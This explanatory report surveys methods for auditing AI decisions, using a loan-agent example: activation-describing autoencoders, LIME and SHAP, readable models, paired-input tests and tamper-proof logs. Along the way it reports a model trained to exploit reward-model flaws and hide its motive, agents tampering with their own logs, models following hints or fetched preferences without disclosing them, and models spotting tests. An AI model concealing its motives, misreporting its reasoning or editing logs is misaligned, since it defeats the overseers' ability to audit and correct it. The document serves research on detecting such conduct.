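An NLA receives no question, so it has less material from which to produce a false answer. If its description of the loan agent's activation mentions nationality, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about nationality. However, the NLA's few passages may describe the layout of the form and omit the subject the auditor cares about.

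### Wrong-language replies

The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was useful before the model's release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but the word probably wasn't the trigger. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne.

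The researchers then counted language names in the descriptions for five such conversations, each with a different language. The language of the eventual reply was named often and well before the reply began, while other foreign languages were hardly mentioned. The model seemed to have inferred, from very little evidence, that the user's native language was not English.

This suggested that somebody might have translated non-English prompts in the training data into English but left the matching answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of a hidden native language. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

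This is a good example of how an NLA can help, because the final evidence doesn't depend on the NLA: anyone with access to the data could read the faulty pairs. It would also have been hard to find these pairs with an oracle, since nobody would have thought to ask whether the model represented an English-speaking user as secretly Russian.

In a similar case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491, the correct answer, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that figure. Researchers then tested this explanation with an attribution graph, a slower method, and the result supported it.

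Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. An auditor could try the same with the loan agent by deleting a reference to the postcode, but a failed edit would prove little because the method works only about half the time even on a rhyme.

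### An audit for a hidden motive

The most demanding published test used a model with a planted motive. Many language models are trained using a second model, called a reward model, that scores their answers. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which supposedly listed 52 odd preferences shared by all reward models. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a more harmful dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

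The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the target and, depending on the test, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the target's training data. To win, it had to discover that the target knew about documented flaws in reward models and was exploiting them, which was the common cause of behaviors such as putting chocolate in an omelette. Finding one of those behaviors was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports against a rubric that two researchers had calibrated on 22 reports they graded by hand.

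Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the win rates without training data. The research paper describes how the picture changed when the auditor could search that data:

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Won 12–15% of the time with it, and under 3% without it |
| All of it | Raised the win rate |
| Only the early data, which included the invented study | No benefit, because searching alone worked well |

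The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of the three settings. It had entries for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The last row is a little surprising because auditors did better with part of the data than with all of it. With all of it, they tended to search the later training stages, where they expected to find the cause, and overlooked the study.

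The first row matters most for outside auditors, who seldom get a company's training data. Successful auditors typically got the model to show a quirk, ran the NLA on the reply and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. The NLA's training texts did not include the invented study, but the researchers had built the NLA from the target model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the study. They would build it the same way in a real audit, so this was not an unfair advantage.

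At a win rate of 12–15%, most audits still failed. If ten auditors worked independently and each had a 13% chance, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one found the motive. Whoever commissioned the audits would then have to recognise the correct report among about nine that missed it. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks that auditors found.

An NLA learns to describe one model, but a software company may sell a bank a fine-tuned copy of that model, which has had some additional training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested unchanged NLAs on twelve fine-tuned copies that were concealing a word. The descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of token positions, so the bank's auditor may not need a new NLA for each copy.

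Another approach is to subtract the original model's activations from the copy's and describe only the difference. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* and recovered the secret word for most of their models. However, a single forbidden word is an easy target, and a slight bias against certain postcodes might be much less obvious in the descriptions.

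### Themes, details and inventions

NLAs often confabulate. In tests of the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, 64% of its claims about the theme were accurate, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about other details. For example, it might correctly identify the dynasty in a text about Korean royal records but name a source that the text never mentioned.

The open NLAs that Anthropic released for other companies' models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four of them and found that the text the model had read contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. One passage gave a singer's stage name and real name. The description correctly said that the passage gave a real name, but offered three wrong ones.

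These descriptions still carried a lot of information. When a second model saw only the description and ten possible continuations of the text, it picked the true one 97% to 99% of the time. An auditor could therefore learn quite reliably that the loan agent was processing something about where the applicant lived, but could be badly misled about which street it was.

More training did not reduce the rate of false claims in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat as training went on, and it rose when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models. A decline would have been natural to expect, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

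Denamganaï (2026) argues in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that training never requires a description to rule out a similar but false one. A test on one such autoencoder used the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The real description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat descriptions that differed from it in one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which, with 35 cases, is only about one and a half standard errors above chance.

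Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that appeared at several of those tokens were more likely to be true. If one description of the loan agent's activations mentions an "immigrant applicant", the auditor should probably ignore it. But if eight neighbouring descriptions mention foreign origin in different words, the auditor has a reason to rerun the application with that information changed.

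A claim that recurs across tokens can still be wrong, since the same verbalizer could make the same mistake at each one. All these accuracy figures also concern claims that somebody can check against the text. Nobody has comparable figures for claims about the model's own reasoning, and accuracy about the text doesn't show that those claims are faithful.

Lek and colleagues also tried changing what training rewards. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a blurred copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the blur. Training then rewards a description for ruling out possibilities, even if it doesn't improve a single best guess of the activation. This reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73% on three models, and the descriptions remained about as informative.

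### One layer at a time

A standard NLA reads a single layer, so what an auditor finds can depend on which layer is chosen. In the hidden-motive audit, the researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found signs of the motive. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual quirks but never reward models. An auditor without that earlier work could easily have chosen the later layer, which Anthropic used for its general evaluations, and concluded that there was no common motive.

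Some information may be missing from the descriptions at every layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model might be unable to describe its own trigger even when other tools can detect it in the activations. This has not yet been an obstacle in Anthropic's audits, but an auditor can't assume that nothing is wrong just because none of the descriptions are worrying.

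### Fifty million tokens of description

NLA descriptions are far longer than the transcript they cover. Each one can run to about 500 tokens and covers a single token of the transcript. Describing every token of a 100,000-token transcript at just one layer would therefore produce up to 50 million tokens. A person could read the transcript in a little over five hours, but would need about 2,600 hours to read the descriptions, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work.

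Generating that much text also takes a lot of computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes more computation than it does for an oracle. The second stage of training for Google's Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours.

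Auditors have to choose which tokens to describe. They could start with the last token before "refuse" and the tokens of the postcode. Random sampling can miss the relevant tokens. For example, Anthropic used 50 random tokens per reply to look for signs that a model suspected a test without saying so. In one test scenario, this flagged fewer replies than simply reading the text, where the model had sometimes stated its suspicion openly.

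An AI reviewer could search or cluster all the descriptions, much as Docent does with transcripts. The auditor would then be reading one model's summary of a second model's partly invented description of a third model's activations. Someone would have to trace each finding back through both the summary and the description before anyone could rely on it.

### The November 2026 improvements

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) addressed several of these problems using the small open model Qwen3-8B. They first built tests that resemble an auditor's work. In one, the model read essays by writers who each had one of nine native languages. When asked directly for the writer's native language, the model was usually more accurate if it was given natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its own activations from reading the essay than if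 it was given the essay itself. Its activations apparently contained information that it could not report when asked.

Another test gave the model clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of these moments contained phrases such as "mock license records". Descriptions of honest transcripts contained such signs only about 1% of the time. An auditor could use these signs to look for moments when the loan agent falsely claimed to have verified an income. However, the results varied too much between training runs for Bazzani and Mossing to use them to compare NLA designs.

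They then made three changes to the standard design. The verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one, which made it better at finding secret words that were easier to detect in early layers. It also received a weighted blend of activations from earlier tokens. In a short final phase of training, a judge model rewarded claims that matched the text and penalised false ones. The combined version beat the standard NLA on most of the tests, and considerably more of its checkable claims were accurate.

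The timing of that last phase mattered. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer of them mainly by becoming vague. For example, a description of a Korean language event at a university became one of an "academic event or presentation", with "likely" and "or" in almost every line. An auditor would find little in such text to contradict or investigate. Keeping the phase to the last 50 rounds largely avoided this.

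To reduce the number of descriptions, the researchers averaged the activations over stretches of up to 256 tokens and described each average. The 100,000-token transcript would then need about 390 descriptions instead of 100,000. Even at 500 tokens each, a person could read them in about ten hours. Averaging worked well for detecting invented results, which left signs across a whole passage, as long as the stretch was no longer than the passage. It worked badly for secret words, which showed up mostly at the first token of a reply. Averaging could also hide a brief influence from a postcode.

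Longer training did not always help. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words, but they got worse at identifying when a book was written and at describing how the model had solved a maths problem. They stopped improving at identifying a blogger's age and at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

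Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some of this information may not be in the activations, and that some may contribute too little to the reconstruction for training to preserve it. The reconstruction score kept rising throughout training. A company that used that score to choose its NLA would have picked the final version, even if its auditors mainly wanted to know how the model reached its answers.

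## The case against relying on explanations in an audit

Written reasoning, AI-written reports and translated activations each give an auditor an account of why a model acted as it did, and each can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Some researchers conclude that an audit shouldn't rely on such accounts. They want auditors to read the model itself where it is simple enough, test how it responds to altered inputs, and consult complete records of what it did.

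The case against relying on explanations predates AI agents. Researchers developed it for models that turn a table of facts about a person into a score. For example, the bank's loan agent might consult a credit-scoring model that takes twenty figures from an applicant's file and returns a number. Scoring models often combine hundreds of small decision trees, so nobody can follow the calculation by reading it. Engineers therefore run separate software afterwards to produce reasons for the score, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation.

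*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation of a black box model is a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a person who receives a single explanation can't tell whether it is wrong in theirs.

Even a second model that matched every output of the first could compute those outputs differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history, and that ProPublica shouldn't have concluded that its formula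 and COMPAS relied on the same factors.

Rudin shows that a short explanation must leave something out, but what it includes can still be true. For example, "the postcode lowered the score" can be true without reproducing the whole model. The auditor still needs other evidence to check it.

### How LIME and SHAP produce reasons

LIME and SHAP are the tools sceptics criticise most, and both remain common in finance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025), for example, uses LIME to give each loan applicant a chart of the factors behind the decision.

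Suppose a scoring model gives 100 points to anyone who earns at least €40,000 and owes no more than €10,000, and 0 to everyone else. An applicant who earns €41,000 and owes €2,000 scores 100. LIME makes many altered copies of this application and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

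Whoever uses LIME has to decide how close a copy must be to the original to count. If only copies within €3,000 count, income falls below its threshold in some of them but debt never reaches its limit, so LIME attributes the score to income alone. If copies up to €20,000 away count, LIME attributes the score to debt as well.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. It compares the applicant with somebody else and divides the difference in their scores among the factors. To do this, it starts from the other person's file, switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, and notes how much the score changes at each step. Since the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders. With two factors, the share for income is:

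½ [*v*(income) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(debt)]

Here *v* is the score when the factors in brackets have the applicant's values and the others keep the comparison person's values.

If the other person has a low income and high debt, switching income first changes nothing, because the debt is still too high. Switching debt then adds 100. In the reverse order, income adds the 100. Each factor therefore earns 50. If the other person has a high income and high debt, switching income never changes the score and switching debt always adds 100, so debt earns everything. SHAP software usually averages over a whole group of people, which can produce any mixture of the two:

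| The applicant compared with | Share for income | Share for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with low income and high debt | 50 | 50 |
| Someone with high income and high debt | 0 | 100 |
| A group with equal numbers of both | 25 | 75 |

All three rows are correct. The model and the applicant are the same, and only the comparison has changed. Yet the applicant would read in one row that income mattered as much as debt, and in another that it didn't matter at all.

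Measuring which explanation is more faithful may not settle the question, because the measures can conflict as well. One common measure removes the factors that an explanation names and checks whether the score falls. Another keeps only those factors and checks whether the score stays the same. If an explanation names only income, and "removing" a factor means giving it a bad value, the explanation passes the first check and fails the second, because a high income is necessary but not sufficient for the 100 points. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures and a third can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

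### The comparison group in credit refusals

The choice of comparison has practical consequences in the United States, where a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually used, but the rules don't prescribe a method for selecting them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the refused applicant with an approved profile and reporting the factors with the largest Shapley values.

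Shanklin and colleagues show how an explanation can mislead even when its arithmetic is right. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit card use add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the card use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and recent applications. But correcting either of the unnamed factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the recorded card balance was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

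Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often changing the comparison group changes the main reason given for refusing credit. They trained a scoring model on simulated credit records, for which they knew every applicant's true risk, and explained each refusal twice. The first explanation compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had just passed, and the second with the just-passing people the model treated as most similar. The main reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. When they kept the comparison fixed and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, it changed for only about 7%, so in this simulation the choice of comparison mattered far more than the model's errors.

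One applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available card credit. The broad group also used 53% on average, but only about half of its members had ever paid late, so comparing the applicant with that group made late payments the main reason, and card use counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so comparing the applicant with them made card use the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

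### How often the methods disagree

Different tools can also explain the same decision in conflicting ways. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 said they had often run into such conflicts. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. In the data on criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

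The disagreement tended to grow with the number of factors. It was severe for a model that classified news articles, where each word was a factor. Most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. This is discouraging for using these tools on a loan agent that reads whole documents, although the model tested was much older and simpler. LIME and SHAP did agree closely on photographs divided into large regions.

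A more recent credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found a milder version of the problem. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them differently. LIME's top factor, whether the borrower owned a home outright, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. This would affect a bank that has to list four reasons more than one that only wants to know roughly what its model uses.

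Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations. Participants justified about a third of their choices by the method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third by which explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here, because it favours plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. These numbers are small, but nobody described an established procedure.

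### Who chooses the explanation

Conflicting explanations can help an engineer looking for a bug, who can follow up each one. They are a bigger problem when whoever supplies them benefits from a particular answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. A loan refusal is adversarial because the bank produces the explanation and the applicant may use it to challenge the bank.

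The bank chooses the explanation tool, its settings and the comparison group. It also chooses among scoring models that are about equally accurate but yield different explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same medical data and found that SHAP could explain their predictions differently even when the models agreed about a patient. They also used a tool that describes changes that would have reversed a decision, and found more than 100 possible explanations for each person in a set of German credit records. A bank could defend any of these choices, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had picked the most convenient one. Companies can also deliberately manipulate such explanations.

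The company makes similar choices when it uses the newer tools, such as which layer a natural language autoencoder reads or which definition of misconduct a scanner uses. An auditor who receives only the finished account can't see what different choices would have shown.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, take the objection further with a mathematical proof. They imagine a person who knows only what type of model a bank uses. After learning the model's score for one applicant, this person can rule out every model of that type that would have given a different score. An explanation should rule out more models, and Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the set that remains is also less complex, which they measure by how well the models in it could fit random labels.

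By this standard, a SHAP explanation of a decision tree of unlimited depth is uninformative. For any number of other applicants, and any set of decisions about them, there is almost always a tree that makes those decisions and still gives the original applicant exactly the same SHAP values. The explanation is therefore not a reliable guide to how the model would treat a changed application, which is what an applicant who wants to try again needs to know.

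The proof relies on the person knowing little about the model. SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees, and some other explanations become informative if the company also guarantees that they change only slowly between similar applicants. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that companies disclose such properties along with the explanation. They find it hard to imagine that these tools in their current form would satisfy the AI Act's right to an explanation.

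The sceptical view still has wide support. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper with nearly fifty authors from universities and companies, argues that experts should certify systems by checking their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. It distinguishes trust, which explanations are supposed to create, from reliance, which can be based on a record of good performance. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that people can't use post-hoc explanations to contest a decision, because such explanations have no formal connection to the process that produced it. That seems too strong for SHAP, which calculates its shares from the model's own outputs, but it is a fair warning about explanations whose connection to the model nobody has tested.

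### Models simple enough to read

Rudin's alternative is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. One example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is:

- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences; or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

The model predicts no arrest if none of its rules apply. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Anyone can see that the model treats young men differently from young women, and can object. Having few inputs also reduces clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

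A computer found these rules by searching for the list that minimises:

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The parameter λ sets the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but the software found this one in under a minute.

Rudin denies that simple models are generally less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the model helped the team more than the choice of method did, because it let them find and correct mistakes in the data.

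Rudin suggests that governments could ban an unreadable model from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would make companies report how well readable models perform on the same task, so that regulators could see how much the extra complexity improves performance. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed Canadian framework, falls between these two rules. For systems with the greatest impact, it gives strong preference to readable models but accepts others if the company rigorously validates their explanations, including by studying whether people find them useful.

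### Tests with changed inputs

Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank's explanations become redundant if an examiner can submit applications to its system and see the results. To check that an explanation matches the system, the examiner would need to run test cases through the system, and could use those cases to look for discrimination directly. It matters that the examiner designs the tests and supplies the data.

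Suppose an examiner runs 1,000 applications from one postcode through the agent twice, once unchanged and once with a postcode from a richer area. The two recommendations agree in 940 cases. The agent refuses only the original in 45 cases and only the altered version in 15. If the postcode had no effect, the 60 disagreements should split about evenly, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand such tests. The examiner can conclude, without knowing how the agent works, that the original postcode raised the refusal rate by about three percentage points.

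The examiner must choose the changes carefully. An applicant's card balance, credit limit and percentage of credit used depend on one another, so changing only one of them describes an applicant who couldn't exist, and the agent's response may mean little. Changing only the postcode could also miss discrimination if the agent infers the same information from a phone number. The examiner can also compare refusal rates between groups, but a difference may have a legitimate cause, such as income.

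Some examiners cannot run such tests. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reads Article 74(12) of the AI Act as letting regulators see a system's outputs for a fixed set of inputs but not submit new ones. A regulator could train an imitation of the system on the recorded outputs and test the imitation instead. But *Rule of Thumb* found many imitations that performed equally well and apparently reached their decisions in different ways, so a test on one might reveal nothing about the original.

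### Flight recorders for AI

After an aircraft accident, investigators rely on a recorder that stores what happened without interpreting it. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an equivalent device, an "ethical black box" that would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could reconstruct an accident.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to software. It recommends that developers and deployers keep, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters and the code that passes instructions to tools. In the loan example, the credit agency might have sent a correction saying that a default belonged to somebody else, and a filter might have deleted the correction before the file reached the model. The model's input would show only that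 the correction was missing, so an auditor would need the filter's input and output to find where it was removed.

Complete logs contain a lot of private information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore suggests publishing redacted versions in incident reports and sharing fuller ones with investigators. It also suggests strictly limiting which customers may use a service that stores no data, since investigators might have nothing to examine after an incident.

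A recorder also has to protect its contents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, points out that a log anyone can edit is not evidence, because a falsified entry looks like a genuine one. OpenAI's own agents have tried to tamper with their logs. NovaFabric's recorder seals each record cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. The paper also warns against treating a second run as a reproduction of the first. Providers change their models without notice, so an investigator who reruns the loan application a month later may be testing a different agent. They can repeat the postcode test after an incident only if somebody has kept both the exact model and the exact input.

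Records are more useful when investigators can compare incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, because general incident databases rarely recorded how agents' failures came about. Each entry links to its evidence and has labels for the cause, mechanism and outcome, including labels for missing information. In 336 of the cases, an agent built on generative AI had itself taken action, and 81 of those caused actual harm. That share mostly reflects which events people disclose, so the bank can't use it to estimate how risky its own agent is.

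### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of explanations point out that many tasks have no simple model. Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables of facts, and nobody has a short list of rules that can read an employer's letter or write a program. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) considers how financial regulators should respond. According to a summary by the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, strictly applying existing guidelines would bar the most advanced models and could deprive banks of better risk-management tools. The paper instead favours requirements that vary with the circumstances.

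A bank can sometimes avoid the choice by using a language model to extract the income and debts from the documents and a simple points system to make the recommendation. An auditor could then read the points system's rules and check the extracted figures against the documents. This wouldn't work for an agent whose whole task requires judgement, such as one that investigates suspected fraud.

Behavioural tests miss anything a model does only when it detects no sign of a test. An agent that receives a thousand pairs of nearly identical applications in one afternoon may well detect that it is being tested. Tests also cover only the changes that the examiner thought to make, so varying the postcode, income and age will not reveal a bias against applications submitted at night.

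The company's freedom to choose the explanation may be easier to fix, because a regulator could make the choice instead. Shanklin and colleagues argue that some options are less arbitrary than others. A refusal notice is supposed to tell applicants where they fell short of approval, which is a reason to compare them with those who only just passed. Official guidance on the US rules already gives that comparison as an example. A rule for factors that matter only in combination is harder to justify, and Shanklin and colleagues leave that question open.

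Finally, an explanation can be a useful lead without being proof. Most of the sceptics accept this. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that the tools help with debugging, and Bordt and colleagues object mainly to using them between opponents. Rudin describes a medical model that had learned to rely on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and was not direct evidence about the patient's body. Rudin writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem.

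In an audit, a false lead does much less harm than a false reassurance. If SHAP lists the postcode as a reason for refusal, the examiner can run the paired test and will soon find out whether the lead was good. The examiner should run the test even if SHAP doesn't list the postcode, because it might have done so with a different comparison group.

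## Do the readable accounts describe what decided the outcome?

An examiner can test a readable account of a decision by finding out through experiment what changes the output, then checking whether the account mentions it. For example, the examiner can change the postcode on a loan application and run it again to learn whether the postcode mattered. Researchers have most often tested written reasoning this way, and more recently descriptions of activations. Written reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer. Descriptions of activations often mention the right subject but seldom explain its effect.

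### The hint experiment

Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a model first answers the question without a hint, and the experimenters save its answer and reasoning. They then ask again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor would choose B. If the model switches to B, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the new reasoning mentions the hint. The study classified 10,276 of these switches.

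In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently failed to mention hints they had used to answer questions. The models mentioned the hints as little as 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). At that rate, an auditor who read the reasoning behind 100 such answers would find the hint mentioned in about 25 of them. In the rest, the model would appear to have worked only from the question.

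A model that is unsure may switch answers at random, and with three other options, about a third of those switches would land on the hinted one. In those cases, the hint would have had no influence to describe in the reasoning. Repeating the question reduces this problem. In a similar test, Bazzani and Mossing had a model answer each question five times with the hint and five times without, and dropped questions on which fewer than four of the five answers agreed.

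A mention doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful either, because the model may have reached its answer some other way. Researchers test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors into it. Šekrst and Geld recount early experiments in which the answer often stayed the same, so in those cases it had not depended on the written steps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study that found similar evidence in the activations, where models settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still working it out.

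### Preferences hidden in a file

An agent often finds the cue that decides its answer in a document it has fetched, and its reasoning is then less likely to disclose that influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that anyone can download, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, after seeing cues about the user's preference. Some cues were plain summaries, while others were raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

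The researchers counted reasoning only if it included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just a mention of the preference. All 15 models met this standard more often when the preference came in the user's message than when a tool returned the same text, and more often for summaries than for raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

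They also calculated how often a model follows the preference silently:

silent share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

The silent share is the percentage of all answers that follow the preference when this is not stated in the reasoning. If half of a model's answers follow the preference, and this is stated in the reasoning in 40% of those cases, the silent share is 30%. The silent share was higher for tool results than for messages on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

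The loan agent would usually be in the least favourable of these situations, because it fetches the credit report with a tool, and a postcode or foreign phone number only suggests where the applicant comes from. An auditor who expects the agent to write "I am treating this applicant as an immigrant" is relying on the kind of disclosure that was rarest in the experiment.

The reasoning also did little to help an AI reviewer, GPT-5.6-Luna, which read transcripts and scored how far each answer had been tailored to the user. Gema and colleagues measured its performance as AUROC, the chance that a reviewer scores a randomly chosen tailored transcript above a randomly chosen untailored one. Guessing gives 0.5, and GPT-5.6-Luna got 0.71 to 0.73 with the reasoning. Adding the reasoning to the context and answer raised AUROC by at most 0.02 when the preference came in a message, and had no detectable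 benefit when it came from a tool.

Simple instructions did not solve the problem. One prompt told the models to name the source of every relevant fact and say how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between preferences in the user's message and those from a tool on seven models, and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently tailored their answers more often to preferences in the user's message.

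These figures may overstate how much the models left out. Each preference has two sides, so an answer can match the user's side by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by excluding questions on which the model took a firm position without any cue. Answers followed the preference only 43% to 58% of the time. If tool results influence a model less than messages do, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches among tool results, which could explain part of the gap. The figures also depend on the judge. GPT-5.6-Luna found more disclosures for every model than the main judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the overall pattern was the same.

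### Tasks that need written work

Supporters of monitoring reply that hint experiments use the wrong kind of task. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it has to write out part of any plan that is too long for one pass. On this view, the written reasoning may omit a professor's remark and still reveal a plan to falsify twelve records without triggering any of the bank's checks.

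The reply is sound for reasoning that a task requires, but a model may write a great deal that the task doesn't require, and writing more doesn't seem to guarantee more disclosure. Gema and colleagues compared settings that make a model reason for longer. When GPT-OSS-120B went from medium to high effort, silent tailoring fell by 5 to 12 percentage points in all four conditions. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear fall at its higher setting, and Inkling, another large open model, showed a clear fall in only one condition.

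A direct test would make the hint hard to use. The experimenters could choose a twenty-step calculation, confirm that the model can't do it without writing out the steps, and then give the correct option as its result. They would look at the cases in which the model used the hint. If the calculation nearly always appeared in the reasoning, the supporters would be right about hard tasks. If the reasoning often showed only an ordinary argument for the answer, the model would have hidden necessary work.

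Even if the supporters were clearly right, the loan refusal would remain unexplained, because a postcode can change a decision without the model writing out any reasoning. Fewer tasks also now require written reasoning, as the estimates for GPT-6 Astra showed.

### Suspicions that the model doesn't write down

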